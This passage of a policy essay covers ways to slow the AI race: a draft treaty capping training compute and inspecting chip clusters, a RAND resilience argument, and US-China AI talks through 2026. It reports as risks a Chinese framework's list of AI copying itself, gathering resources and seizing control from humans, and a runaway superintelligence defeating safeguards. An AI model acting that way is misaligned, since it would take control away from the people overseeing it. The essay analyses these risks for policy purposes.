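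Governments will probably spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects, whether or not this is a declared strategy. This may discourage an open push for dominance, such as the Manhattan Project-style program that a congressional commission proposed in 2024. It is much less likely to stop several companies from improving their models a little each month.

### A verified halt

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to solve the verification problem in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China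 that would stop the most dangerous work until it could proceed safely, while letting people keep using existing AI models.

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. xAI used about 500 times that amount for Grok 4, and Alibaba used 15 times as much for Qwen3-Max, so developers could not train another model at either scale. They could still do smaller runs, but the larger of these would need supervision.

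To enforce the limit, governments would first find the chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could monitor its use. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly build up another supply. The draft prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face sanctions and, in the worst case, sabotage or military action against their AI facilities.

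This proposal would require the most from China, whose government would have to let foreigners inspect its data centres. The United States would have to do the same. In return, neither country would have to accept the other's victory. The treaty would also largely preserve the American lead, since both sides would stop where they were. That should appeal to people in Washington who fear that any slowdown helps China, but it might also lead Beijing to refuse to sign or to ask for something in exchange, such as access to chips for ordinary uses.

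One objection is that China could hide some of its chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then take about five years to reach the limit, so small clusters are not much of a danger. A thousand chips would take about a month, and a government could probably hide them because they need only about as much electricity as a medium-sized factory. But those thousand chips would need about 40 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. Repeating it in a few months would take around 100,000 chips and a power supply that satellites could probably find.

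Better algorithms are the more serious problem, because they let developers get the same result with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, in less than six years a developer could match Grok 4 without exceeding the treaty's limit. The hidden cluster of a thousand chips, which posed little danger at first, could then produce such a model in a month.

This is why the draft also restricts research, although research is much harder to inspect than a data center because a few people can do it and keep their ideas in a notebook. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spying. An American law against publishing certain AI research would face a First Amendment challenge, and outsiders would find it hard to know whether China was enforcing its own ban. Each year of delay also makes the treaty harder to verify. The institute's researchers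 think their proposal would have been sufficient with the technology of 2025 but admit that progress could weaken it.

Arms control offers a precedent for starting with a more limited agreement. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because countries could detect only the first three kinds from far away. An early AI agreement could similarly cover only very large training runs and the chips they require. It would leave much of the danger unaddressed, but each government could check most of what the other had promised.

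The researchers also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. Lifland still treats it as one of two possible models for the slowdown he wants the United States to negotiate. The treaty's threat of force makes it more like MAIM than the argument between their supporters suggests. The main difference is that a government would have already agreed to limits, so a rival that attacked would be enforcing those limits rather than acting on its own guess about what was dangerous.

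### Winning by having fewer disasters

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (July 2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson assumes that the race will continue and asks what would help a country win it. He describes five related contests: developing the most advanced AI, adopting it throughout the economy, supplying it to the rest of the world, using it for military and intelligence work, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. A country could develop the most advanced AI and still do badly overall.

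Jackson's argument depends on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complicated system whose parts react quickly to each other, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. People have little time to understand what is happening, so some accidents will get past any safety device. AI agents act fast, and companies are adding them to systems that are already complicated. Jackson cites a survey of companies that use AI in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them.

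He therefore thinks countries should aim for the largest net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 100 units of wealth a year, but loses 40 to accidents. Another starts two years later with the same annual gains, but has better safeguards and loses only 20. Eight years after the first country started, both have accumulated 480 units, and the slower country then moves ahead.

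The United States could follow this advice without China's cooperation. It could start with hospitals, power companies and local governments, which would need backup systems and practice at working without AI. These preparations would also help against Chinese hackers, so officials could support them whatever they believe about extinction. They make a delay in adopting AI less frightening too, because a country that uses the time to prepare may later recover what it lost by waiting.

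The numbers in the example are invented, though, and real ones could make speed the better choice. If the early country lost 20 units a year, as its rival does, the slower country would never catch up. The argument also assumes that a country can survive coming second. If the first country to develop superintelligence could use its lead to disarm everyone else, the slower one would not have eight years to benefit from its caution.

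Resilience helps least against the danger described in the extinction warnings. Jackson is mainly concerned with futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which societies suffer accidents and recover. A power company can restore its network after a faulty AI agent shuts it down, but backup generators would not give people back control of a superintelligence that was working against them. Resilience might make the early stages less dangerous by limiting what a runaway system could reach. It would not slow the development of more capable systems, which could eventually get past those defences.

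### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. China's Foreign Ministry described the discussion as in-depth, professional and constructive, but said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, and the two sides announced no joint commitments.

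In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify this, and neither government had been planning to give the decision to a machine. But it shows that the two countries can agree on a limit to AI in an area where they compete.

Chinese officials have also described loss of control in terms that Evan Hubinger or Paul Christiano might recognise. In September 2024, TC260, a government standards committee, published an AI safety framework that listed the danger of AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to take control from humans. The framework suggests that Chinese negotiators would already be familiar with the problem, though it doesn't commit Beijing to slowing down.

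The two governments resumed talks on AI in May 2026. After Trump hosted Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names may refer to the same thing, since American officials now use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

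The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese servers, Beijing might assume that the US government had sent them. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but Washington would have to know about the break-in and Beijing would have to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

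Amodei praised the incident channel in November but still wanted Washington to pursue wider coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing may not accept that combination. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, criticized his September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The newspaper often takes a harder line than Chinese diplomats, but its complaint is easy to understand given the essay's proposals on chips. By the start of December, the two governments had not agreed to slow AI development.

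China and the United States also disagree about where to negotiate. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. The US government prefers to deal with other countries directly. On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. At the same session Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued against new international bodies. He had told the council a year earlier that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

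His position would make it difficult to set up an inspectorate like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but it would not rule out every kind of verification. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, a proposal close to the lowest of Amodei's four levels. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, they sent their own inspectors to each other's bases without needing a new international organisation.
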